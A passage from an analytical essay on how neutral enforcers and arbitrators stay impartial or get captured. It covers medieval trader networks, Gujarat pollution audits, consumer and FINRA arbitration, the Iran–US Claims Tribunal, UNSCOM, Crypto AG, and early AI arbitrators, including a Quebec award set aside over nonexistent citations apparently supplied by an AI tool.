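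A boycott like this has no judge to bribe, but merchants can punish someone because of a rumour. When word spread that a Jerusalem trader called Abūn ben Sadaqa had embezzled another Maghribi's money, he complained that people were ashamed to receive his letters. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. False accusers also ran some risk to their reputations. Around 1040 Ya'qūb ibn 'Allān, a merchant in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and people who owed the agent money stopped paying him. A Jewish community leader reassured the agent that Ya'qūb was known for making such claims.

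The protection also didn't extend beyond the group. Only about 2% of the agents in Greif's sample were Muslims. Outsiders couldn't expect future work from the other members, so a good reputation within the group was worth less to them and did less to deter cheating.

Edwards and Ogilvie disputed this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008). They argued that the Maghribis used the formal legal system and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition had existed. In his reply, Greif went through five of the disputed cases. One disagreement was over where Abūn's accusers spoke. Edwards and Ogilvie used an English translation that said "court", but the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. Greif also counted the lawsuits in Edwards and Ogilvie's sources and found only four disputes over agents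 in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones.

That count is less decisive than it looks, because the traders didn't file their papers systematically and court records may have ended up elsewhere. Ya'qūb's case can also support either side. He went to court several times, which suggests he thought it worth trying. When that failed, he threatened to denounce the agent to Jewish communities "in east and west", so he evidently thought publicity might work.

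The positions have since moved closer together. According to a timeline that Greif published in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, his critics first called the legal system the main means of enforcement, but by 2012 they said the evidence was too thin to judge its relative importance. The timeline is partisan, but it quotes their papers directly. In the later version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally. Greif says he always accepted that the Maghribis used courts, for example to register agreements and make cheating public. Greif has the stronger argument about the letters, which show that reputation spread beyond the people directly involved in a dispute. It is still uncertain whether reputation was the main means of enforcement.

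### Features that recur

In most of these accounts, the enforcer had more to gain from future business than from betraying anyone. The judge in the model could lose fees, the counts could lose revenue from their fairs, and the podestà could lose a generous salary and perhaps a post in another city. Becker and Stigler's remedy for bribery also depends on the enforcer having something to lose.

It also mattered that judges had few ties to the parties. The counts were not merchants, and Genoa worked hard to keep its podestà from forming ties with the city's clans. An AI system has no relatives who could marry into a clan, but the company that runs it may have customers, investors and a home government among the parties, so rules like Genoa's would have to cover the company.

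The enforcer usually had little force of its own and relied on others to act on its findings or fight beside it. This limited the damage it could do, but it also made the system depend on conditions the enforcer didn't control, such as frequent trade at the fairs or clans of similar strength. The counts, by contrast, had plenty of force and used it fairly for about a century, until a ruler with other priorities inherited their position.

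Three cases only weakly support general rules, especially when historians chose them because they worked for a while. They aren't fully independent either, since Greif is the main source for two of them and all three accounts rely on similar game theory. The breakdowns are probably better evidence than the successes, because Philip IV's seizures and the Visconti's control of Pisa's podestà are documented events that don't depend on a model of why the institutions had worked. In both places the office survived, and whoever gained control of it could use it for their own ends.

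## What happened when one side chose or paid the auditor or arbitrator?

Neither of Genoa's clans could choose or pay the podestà by itself. Modern enforcers often lack that protection. Companies usually hire their own auditors, and many choose the arbitration firm that will hear disputes with their customers. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

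### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

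Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half of the plants, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
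2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the real cost of the work and a small profit.
3. They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

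Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The table shows the share of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys that fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

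At the plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of these readings as over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, though the table shows that auditors still misreported some readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants. So the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Nor did it come from the extra income making auditors more honest in general, because then they would have reported more honestly at both kinds of plant.

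About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

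The four changes were introduced as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on two of them. When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants with assigned auditors relative to the others, which suggests that the bonuses helped, unless something else changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that the re-checks also mattered. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently had a re-check became more accurate at plants that hired them directly, presumably because they realised that their audits there could now be checked too. Random assignment and central payment always came together, so their effects can't be separated.

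Duflo and colleagues think the measures depended on one another. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and carried on as before if nobody had re-checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought them clients if they had not been assigned at random.

A 20% re-check rate is also much better at catching habitual cheating than a single corrupt ruling. If the checks fell independently, an auditor who falsified readings at ten plants would have about an 89% chance of at least one re-check at those plants, compared with 20% for an auditor who lied only once. By Becker and Stigler's condition, the one-time liar would need a job worth four times the bribe to stay honest.

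The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. But they raised the money for the central pool themselves, and a permanent scheme would need another source of funds that the plants couldn't control.

### The National Arbitration Forum

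The National Arbitration Forum was a Minnesota company that arbitrated consumer debts across the United States. Credit card companies named it in their customer agreements, which often barred customers from going to court. The Forum earned fees when lenders brought claims, so it depended on lenders for its business even without any secret ties to them.

In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the Forum for hiding much closer ties to debt collectors. According to her *Complaint*, a group of New York investment funds called Accretive had paid $42 million, through funds with a different name, for 40% of the affiliate that ran the Forum's arbitrations. Accretive also owned most of Axiant, a debt collector that worked closely with the law firm Mann Bracken. In 2006, Mann Bracken and a firm that later merged into it filed 58% of the Forum's 214,000 debt claims.

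Swanson also quoted an internal e-mail in which a Forum executive wrote, "I cannot overstate our concern over the Mann Bracken relationship", and proposed using a new fund so that no public information would connect Accretive with the investment. Meanwhile, the Forum told consumers on its website that it was "not affiliated with any party". Swanson alleged that the Forum paid sales staff commissions for persuading companies to name it in contracts and file claims with it. Swanson also quoted a Forum sales presentation that described customers who ask what arbitration is and then "basically hand you the money".

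The Forum denied the allegations, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's alert *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009). It settled less than a week after the suit began, without admitting guilt, and agreed to stop handling consumer arbitrations by 24 July. It kept other work, such as disputes over internet domain names. The news report *State gets arbitrator to halt its work* says the Forum cited legal costs, the economy and uncertainty about future legislation as its reasons for leaving. The e-mails make the hidden ownership hard to dismiss, but the case settled before a trial could test the evidence.

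Even a trial might not have settled whether the Forum's rulings were biased. Minnesota sued over consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising, so its case was mainly about what the Forum had told the public. San Francisco's 2008 lawsuit had gone further. It alleged, according to the Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General*, that the Forum was an "arbitration mill" that ruled for debt collectors whether or not consumers owed the money.

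The Forum's defence was that lenders did no better with it than in court. Claims Journal's *Minnesota AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Firm* (2009) quotes its figures, in which lenders won 93.8% of debt collection cases in arbitration and over 96% in court. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a high win rate as proof of bias, but it doesn't show that the Forum was neutral. If 94 of every 100 people whom lenders pursue owe the money, a perfect judge would rule for the lender 94 times and a completely captured one 100 times. Lenders might also send different kinds of cases to court and to arbitration, which could easily hide a gap of six cases in 100.

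### When one side knows the arbitrators

Companies that arbitrate often, known as repeat players, may also win more because they settle their weak cases. Suppose a brokerage firm faces 100 complaints, of which 50 are justified. If it settles 40 of the justified ones and fights the remaining 60 complaints, a neutral arbitrator will rule for the firm in 50 of those 60 cases, or 83%. To detect bias, researchers need a comparison that doesn't depend on which cases the firm chose to fight.

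Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, found one in a study of about 4,700 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers. Almost all brokerage contracts send such disputes to arbitration under FINRA, the industry's regulator. FINRA draws up a random list of possible arbitrators. For a decade from 2007, a typical list had ten names, and each side could strike four and rank the rest. The remaining arbitrator with the best combined ranking got the job. These rules treat the two sides identically, so they would pass the test of swapping the parties' names.

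In otherwise similar cases, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awards 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000. In the 536 cases for which Egan and colleagues had the full lists of candidates, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the job than those who gave above-average ones. The strength of the case can't explain this gap, because the comparison is between candidates for the same case. If both sides knew who was generous, each would strike the other's favourites, and neither kind of arbitrator would have an advantage.

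The likely explanation is that firms know the arbitrators and customers don't. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private lists of whom to strike, while most customers go through arbitration only once. Customers who hired specialist lawyers got arbitrators who typically awarded 8 points more than the arbitrators who heard customers without a lawyer.

In 2007, FINRA cut the number of names each side could strike from unlimited to four per list, and the firms' advantage fell by more than half. That drop would be expected if the advantage came from striking names. It fits less well with the possibility that firms waited to see who would hear a case and settled whenever the arbitrator looked generous, which would leave too few generous arbitrators among the cases that reached an award. The rule change gave firms no obvious reason to settle those cases less often.

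### How the whole pool tilts

FINRA's arbitrators earn nothing unless the parties select them, so they have a reason to avoid a reputation for generosity. In Egan and colleagues' model, an arbitrator who thinks a fair award is *b* chooses to award *a*, and expects a payoff of

*P*(*a*) × (*F* − *θ*|*a* − *b*|),

where *P*(*a*) is the chance of selection, *F* is the fee, and *θ* measures how much the arbitrator dislikes departing from a fair award. Firms strike the most generous arbitrators and uninformed customers strike at random, so *P* falls as *a* rises.

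Egan and colleagues use a fee of $1,200 and estimate that shading an award by one percentage point bothers an arbitrator about as much as losing $100. If shading awards by 3 points raised an arbitrator's chance of selection from 10% to 15%, being fair would have an expected value of $120 (0.10 × $1,200) and shading would have one of $135 (0.15 × ($1,200 − $300)), so the arbitrator would shade. Others on the list face the same temptation, and an arbitrator who stays fair while they shade becomes more likely to be struck from the list.

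In the full model, customers receive 53% of what they claim on average, but would receive 61% if FINRA assigned arbitrators at random. The difference is about $60,000 per case. Roughly 60% of it comes from firms picking the friendlier arbitrators on the list, and the other 40% from arbitrators in general becoming friendlier to firms. A customer with an expert lawyer can avoid only the loss from firms' picks. These figures are less certain than the 50% gap in selection, because they depend on the model's assumptions about what arbitrators privately consider fair.

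The model also predicts that doubling arbitrators' fees would cost customers another $45,000 per case. This is a problem for Becker and Stigler's proposal to pay enforcers well so that they have a lot to lose, because higher pay also gives enforcers more reason to please whoever controls their next job. FINRA arbitrators lose work by displeasing the firms. The auditors in Gujarat also earned more under the reform, but the plants had no say in whether those auditors worked again.

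Letting the parties choose is much safer when both are well informed. The model predicts that striking names then removes the most extreme candidates on both sides, and that awards vary 68% less than arbitrators' own views of what is fair. This procedure might suit two rival governments, which would each have the resources to study every candidate, but it would suit a company and its customers badly.

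Publishing arbitrators' records helps only those who can use them. FINRA publishes its awards and tells customers which past cases each listed arbitrator has decided, so a customer could work out which arbitrators are generous, but Egan and colleagues doubt that many would. The records did let them measure the tilt. Cheap AI tools that ranked arbitrators for every customer might remove most of it, since their model predicts average awards of about 60% if all customers were as well informed as firms. But if the arbitrators were AI models, a company could run thousands of practice disputes through each one before choosing which to name in its contracts, so customers would need access to the same tests.

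Random assignment still requires trusting whoever runs the lottery. FINRA had the accounting firm Ernst & Young verify that its lists were random. The Forum normally chose the arbitrators itself, and even if it had drawn them by an honest lottery, it would still have depended on lenders for its income. An AI developer that earned a fee whenever a company named its model in a contract would have the same incentive to please companies, even if it assigned cases to copies of the model at random.

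## Have rival states ever had an enforcer they could both trust?

Letting both sides choose the arbitrators should be safest when each side has the resources to study every candidate, as governments do. The best test so far is the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, a court in The Hague that the two hostile governments created in 1981.

### A tribunal between enemies

In November 1979 Iranian students took the staff of the American embassy in Tehran hostage, and President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. No Iranian official would meet an American, so Algeria carried messages between them. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) sets out the resulting deal, which began with an exchange much like the bicycle sale. The United States would move Iranian money, gold and securities worth $7.955 billion into escrow at the Bank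 of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money would be released once Algeria certified that all 52 hostages had left Iran. If either government gave notice to withdraw and 72 hours passed without that certification, the money would go back to the United States.

Americans had also filed some 450 lawsuits against Iran, and courts had set aside much of the frozen money to cover possible judgments. The United States agreed to cancel the lawsuits and send the claims to the new Tribunal. The US Supreme Court upheld the cancellation, but said that being optimistic about the claimants' chances there would take "a degree of naivety" that nobody should demand even of judges.

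Iran and the United States each appoint three of the nine judges on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, and those six choose three more from other countries. Most cases go by lot to a chamber with one Iranian, one American and one neutral judge, according to the Tribunal's own description. If the six can't agree on a neutral judge, either government can ask an outsider, called the appointing authority, to pick one, so neither can stop the Tribunal by rejecting every candidate. An outsider had to choose in 1984, after the first president resigned and several rounds of talks failed. The chief judge of the Dutch Supreme Court appointed a West German professor, according to President Reagan's report to Congress (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 2024). It happened again in 2017, according to the Geneva Academy's *The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal Chooses Nicolas Michel, President of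 our Board* (2017), and the judges the two governments had appointed then unanimously made Michel president.

A chamber of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal needs two of its three judges to agree on an award. Suppose the American judge thinks a claim is worth $10 million, the Iranian judge thinks it is worth nothing, and the neutral judge thinks it is worth $4 million. The neutral judge can usually get a majority for $4 million, because the American would rather have that than no decision. One American judge wrote in an opinion that an award contained so many errors that dissenting would have been easier, but the Iranian judge had already dissented, and a second dissent would have left the claimants with nothing. The majority rule probably helped Iran a little, since Iran could tolerate delay and the claimants could not. Boycotting meetings was less useful, because the other two judges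 could go ahead alone. In one filing, an Iranian judge accused two colleagues of "hypocrisy" for meeting and issuing awards without him.

### The money in the Dutch bank

Awards to Americans came out of a security account. As American banks released Iranian deposits, half went to Iran and half into the account, until it held $1 billion. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up, and anything left after the last award would go back to Iran. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981), records that the account is in the name of Algeria's central bank and exists only to secure and pay awards against Iran. Lagergren, the president who resigned in 1984, describes it in *Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (1990) as a counterweight to the court orders that American claimants had lost.

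In 1982 Iran claimed the right to disqualify Nils Mangård, a neutral Swedish judge, by its own decision, a dispute reported as *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982). He kept his seat, and on 3 September 1984 two of the Iranian judges physically attacked him to try to keep him out of the Tribunal. Regular proceedings stopped two days later, and the United States filed a challenge to remove both attackers. Iran replaced them within months, and the Tribunal resumed work.

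By the end of that September the account had paid American claimants just over $306 million. They had won 111 awards, 76 of which recorded negotiated settlements. A special chamber kept approving settlements while everything else was suspended. Iran had also agreed to drop its attempts to have Dutch courts overturn some of the awards.

The arrangement didn't depend on goodwill. The two governments had no diplomatic relations, and two of the judges had just assaulted a third. But Iran couldn't keep the money by refusing to pay, because a Dutch bank already held it. If Iran had walked out, it would have lost its chance to contest the claims. It also had reasons to stay, since it had its own claims against the United States and would get back whatever the account didn't pay out.

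The best evidence that the deposit mattered is that the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal could readily pay out money Iran had already deposited, but had trouble getting Iran to deposit more. Lagergren wrote in 1990 that Iran had "faithfully fulfilled" its duty to refill the account, but in November 1992 Iran stopped. A 1996 settlement moved $15 million into the account, according to a Tribunal document, but the balance stayed too low. The United States asked the Tribunal to order Iran to restore the full $500 million. According to the Tribunal's case report, Iran replied that it had no such duty if the account could cover future awards. In December 2000 the Tribunal ruled that Iran had broken its obligation, and the two governments were soon back before it, arguing over Iran's compliance. By then the Tribunal had decided nearly all the private claims, which left Iran with little to lose.

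No such account secured awards against the United States. In May 1987 the US government agreed to return about $454 million of Iranian money held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, after a delay described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds*. Iran's multibillion-dollar claims against the United States were still pending in February 2026, according to Smyth's *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* (2026). Both governments still fight over the judges, but now they do so in writing. *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports*, edited by Caplan, contains challenges from 2010 by Iran against three judges and by the United States against one.

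The Tribunal also had an easier job than most treaty enforcers because it had a closed list of about 3,800 claims, most of the evidence was on paper, and money could settle nearly every claim. Two rivals that agreed not to build a weapon could deposit money to cover a fine for building it, but they couldn't deposit compliance itself.

### Do international judges favour their own states?

The Tribunal was designed on the assumption that judges will lean towards the government that appointed them, so someone else has the deciding vote. Research on other courts suggests that this is wise. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) studied the UN's court for disputes between states. The court has fifteen permanent judges, and a state with no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint one for its case. Posner and de Figueiredo used the court's votes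 since 1946 to test whether judges were more likely to support a state that had appointed them, or one that resembled their own state in wealth, political system or culture.

Judges voted for their own state about 90% of the time. That figure alone doesn't prove bias, because some of those states deserved to win. But if each side in a dispute has its own judge, and each judge backs their own side in 90% of cases, the two judges must disagree in at least 80% of cases, despite hearing the same evidence and applying the same law. That is hard to explain without bias. The same tendency appears in cases from 2005 to 2016.

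If each side has a judge, the two judges' biases roughly cancel out. A smaller bias that many judges share can do more damage. Posner and de Figueiredo also found strong evidence that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own. Suppose the two home judges' votes cancel out, and each of the other thirteen judges has a 55% chance of supporting the richer state in cases that should be a toss-up. If they voted independently, the richer state would win about 64% of the time. Real judges influence each other, so this is only a rough guide. Two rivals who each appoint a judge should therefore worry most about the biases the remaining judges share.

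Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about the European Court of Human Rights, where the usual case is an individual suing a government and a judge from the accused state always sits. Voeten used published dissents to compare judges who disagreed on the same case. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments, but none that judges systematically acted on cultural or geopolitical loyalties. Judges differed most clearly in how far they deferred to governments in general. Those from former socialist countries were more likely than others to rule against their own governments.

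A biased judge also has limited influence there, because in a chamber of seven, one vote changes the result only if the other six split evenly. But few of these cases are between states, so the International Court of Justice offers better evidence of how judges behave when their own state faces a rival.

If career worries cause some of the bias, removing them should reduce it. Until 2010, judges at the human rights court served renewable six-year terms. A reform then gave them a single nine-year term. Stiansen (2022), in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, used this change to separate the effect of wanting another term from the effect of governments choosing sympathetic judges. Ending reappointment significantly reduced judges' tendency to favour the states that had nominated them. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence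 and impartiality*, found that after the reform, more of the judges' opinions criticised the states that had appointed them and fewer defended those states.

Hermansen and Naurin, in *Shaping the Bench*, doubt that renewable terms are such a problem. They studied reappointments to the European Union's main court, where the judges vote in secret. Governments still dropped some judges whose ideology they disliked, but kept most of them, partly because a judge whom colleagues respect has more influence over the law. This is fair evidence about which judges keep their jobs, but weaker evidence about how they rule while hoping to keep them. The change at the human rights court tests that more directly. FINRA's arbitrators face a stronger version of the same pressure, since they lose work if brokerage firms dislike their awards.

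### The trade court with no judges

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) used to hear appeals in trade disputes between governments. Its seven members served four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. Every WTO member had to accept each appointment, which should have kept out anyone with an obvious bias but also let a single government keep every seat empty by blocking appointments.

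The United States blocked one member's reappointment in 2016, then began blocking all new appointments. In December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a new appeal, and that member's term ended in November 2020. All seven seats were still empty at the start of 2026. *Impartiality US Influence In International Trade Courts* says the United States politicised appointments, arguably to the point of breakdown.

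Lower panels still rule on disputes, but a losing government can appeal to the empty court, which leaves the ruling without legal force. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". In 2020 the European Union, China and several others agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead, but the United States has not joined.

American officials complained that the Appellate Body missed its deadlines and invented obligations that governments had never accepted, especially about duties on goods sold below their normal price. If they were right, the court had departed from its terms, and members needed some way to correct it. But vetoing appointments was a blunt way to do that, because it also shut the court down for more than 160 other members. The Claims Tribunal has avoided this problem because an outsider can fill an empty seat.

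### Inspectors with borrowed equipment

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created UNSCOM, a commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its teams supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions, and their investigations helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

UNSCOM had no spies, satellites or aircraft of its own. Governments lent it most of its experts, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Because Iraq was hiding documents and equipment, the inspectors began intercepting Iraqi communications, with help from several intelligence services. The organisations that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same intercepts were useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

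The United States went further. Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* in March 1999 that American intelligence had hidden equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' surveillance cameras. It used the equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications for about three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and was at least partly right. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and UNSCOM never returned.

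UNSCOM's findings about weapons may still have been accurate, since an outsider had captured part of its equipment without needing to change its conclusions. The capture still mattered, because a government that lets inspectors in wants to know that they will use what they see only for the agreed purpose. UNSCOM's replacement hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. Iraq admitted them in 2002, but only under threat of war.

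Iraq also had little incentive to cooperate, because it had reason to doubt that it would be rewarded for disarming. The Security Council had said it would lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports once Iraq disarmed, which made the oil trade a kind of collateral. But in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that disarmament alone should end the sanctions. The United States had a veto on the Security Council, so one of Iraq's enemies could block the return of the collateral even if Iraq disarmed.

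### The neutral company that two spy agencies owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. It wasn't an enforcer, but governments trusted it because it came from a neutral country, which is one reason they might trust an enforcer.

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, for about $5.75 million. They hid their ownership behind a law firm in Liechtenstein and had the machines designed with weaknesses that let them read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company going until 2018. Greg Miller, working with German and Swiss broadcasters, reported this in the *Washington Post* in 2020, using internal histories written for the two agencies.

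Iran and Algeria were among the customers, so the United States was reading some of their messages while Algeria mediated in the hostage crisis. Bobby Ray Inman, who then ran the National Security Agency (NSA), told Miller that he could answer about 85% of Carter's questions about how Iran was reacting. Algeria could mediate honestly and still have its messages read by one side. The exchange worked anyway because it didn't depend on secrecy. The money would move when the hostages left Iran, and everyone could see whether they had left.

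Customers had some chances to notice the weaknesses. Peter Frutiger, an engineer at the company, apparently fixed them in Syria's machines without permission. The company fired him in 1977, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months, but kept using the machines. The Soviet Union and China, which could make their own machines, never bought any. This suggests that powerful states may refuse to depend on any supplier they don't control, however neutral it appears.

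### Who controlled what

The Claims Tribunal and the failures differ mainly in who controlled the appointments, money, equipment and collateral.

| | Who chose the people | Who paid | Who supplied the equipment | Who held the collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims Tribunal | Each side a third, and an outsider if they couldn't agree on the rest | Both governments, equally | It needed little beyond documents | A Dutch bank, in the name of Algeria's central bank |
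| Appellate Body | All WTO members, each with a veto | All WTO members | It needed little beyond documents | Nobody |
| UNSCOM | The UN, relying on staff lent by governments | Iraqi funds and donor governments | Mostly the United States and its allies | The Security Council, where the United States had a veto |
| Crypto AG | Two spy agencies, in secret | Its customers | The company itself | Nobody |

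Equal funding was not enough by itself. The Appellate Body's members shared its costs, but it still failed, and Crypto AG's customers paid for the machines that exposed their messages. In each failure, one government or a pair of allies controlled something that the enforcer or its users needed. The Tribunal's arrangements left Iran and the United States with much less to take control of.

Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most. The Tribunal also had the advantage of needing almost no equipment. It could read contracts and bank records, while UNSCOM had to search a country whose government was hiding things. Somebody would have to supply an AI enforcer with chips, software and updates, so in that respect it would be closer to UNSCOM.

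### Guarantees backed by force

In some agreements, there is nothing to deposit as a guarantee. To end a civil war, rebels usually have to hand over their weapons and territory, and afterwards they can't punish a government that breaks its word. This is an acute form of Fearon's commitment problem. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter argued that this problem explains why so few civil wars end in negotiated peace. Between 1940 and 1990, about 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did.

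Walter studied 41 civil wars from that period to see what happened when the two sides negotiated. If an outside power promised to enforce the terms, the negotiations always succeeded, whatever the two sides' aims, ideology or ethnicity. If nobody did, they usually failed. She argues that this is because a guarantor can protect both armies while they disarm, when each is most exposed to attack by the other.

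The record is striking, but outside powers choose which agreements to guarantee. Suppose guarantees make no difference, and that ten peace deals are easy, with a 90% chance of lasting, and ten are hard, with a 20% chance. If guarantors back eight of the easy deals and two of the hard ones, 76% of the guaranteed deals should last, compared with 34% of the others, so the guarantees would look very effective. Only a minority of the 41 wars reached a settlement, so Walter's data can't fully rule out this kind of selection.

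The selection could also go the other way, if outsiders mostly step in where peace is most fragile. Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases and still cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. Walter's result is therefore less likely to come only from guarantors picking easy wars. But most peacekeepers monitor a ceasefire and have little power to impose one, so Fortna's finding is better evidence for outside help in general than for guarantees backed by force.

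Walter's guarantors also differ from a neutral judge. She argues that an outside power's promise is credible only if that power is willing to use force and has its own interest in keeping the peace. A guarantor with an interest in the country may want more than peace. Lebanon's civil war ended after the Taif Agreement of 1989, which Syrian troops helped enforce. They stayed until 2005, and Syria dominated Lebanese politics for most of that time.

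## Do today's AI models judge both sides alike?

Ties to a home government and the desire for reappointment are two common sources of bias in human judges. A language model has neither, but it could still lean towards one side because of the text it learned from, the instructions it received or the way a party wrote its case. Language models already draft decisions in some real disputes, and two experiments have compared their rulings with those of American federal judges.

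### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association, one of the largest private providers of arbitration, opened an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles construction disputes between two parties who submit everything in writing. Both have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes four steps:

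1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The system summarises each side's submission, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and issues the award.

The second step is an easy and sensible safeguard, because each party can correct a misunderstanding before anyone knows who will win. But it doesn't show the parties how the system will weigh their arguments.

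*The AI Arbitrator*, an article by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, says the system learned from many of the Association's past construction awards and from examples labelled by experts. Any bias in those awards could pass into the drafts. If past arbitrators habitually gave builders 5% too little, a model that reproduced their reasoning perfectly would do the same, and a reviewer with the same habits would not notice the error. Zetlin & De Chiara's *AI-Powered Construction Arbitration Launched by the American Arbitration Association* (2025) says the Association developed the system with a branch of the consulting firm McKinsey. A consulting firm can easily have builders or property owners as clients, so Genoa's rules about local ties would be worth applying here too.

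The American Arbitration Association's published results are about speed and cost. Its fact sheet (American Arbitration Association, 2025) advertised savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time, but it came out the month before the service opened, so those figures can't come from live cases. Its product page now puts the cost saving at 35–45%, but none of these figures shows whether builders and owners get equal treatment. It would be more useful to know how often the human arbitrators change the outcome of a draft, and in whose favour. Much of the saving presumably comes from the human doing less work, and a reviewer who does less is less likely to catch a biased draft.

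### The award that a Quebec court set aside

The human signature matters because the winner needs a court to enforce the award if the loser refuses to pay. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind.

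A residential care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a Montreal health authority for places it had kept available. Their agreement gave the provider 90 days to file a notice of disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the notice arrived in August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. In his reasoning, he cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed.

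The court had no power to correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, and it wasn't clear that he had made one. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. The judge set the award aside because the parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to his own decision. The judge concluded from the invented sources that he had handed part of the job to an AI tool and failed to check its output.

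The arbitrator gave a different account to the journal Global Arbitration Review, as Mayer Brown reports. He said he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he didn't check. If that is true, he made the decision himself, and the finding that he delegated his authority seems too strong. The judgment's narrower argument, that looking up the cases might have made him reconsider, still applies even if his account is true.

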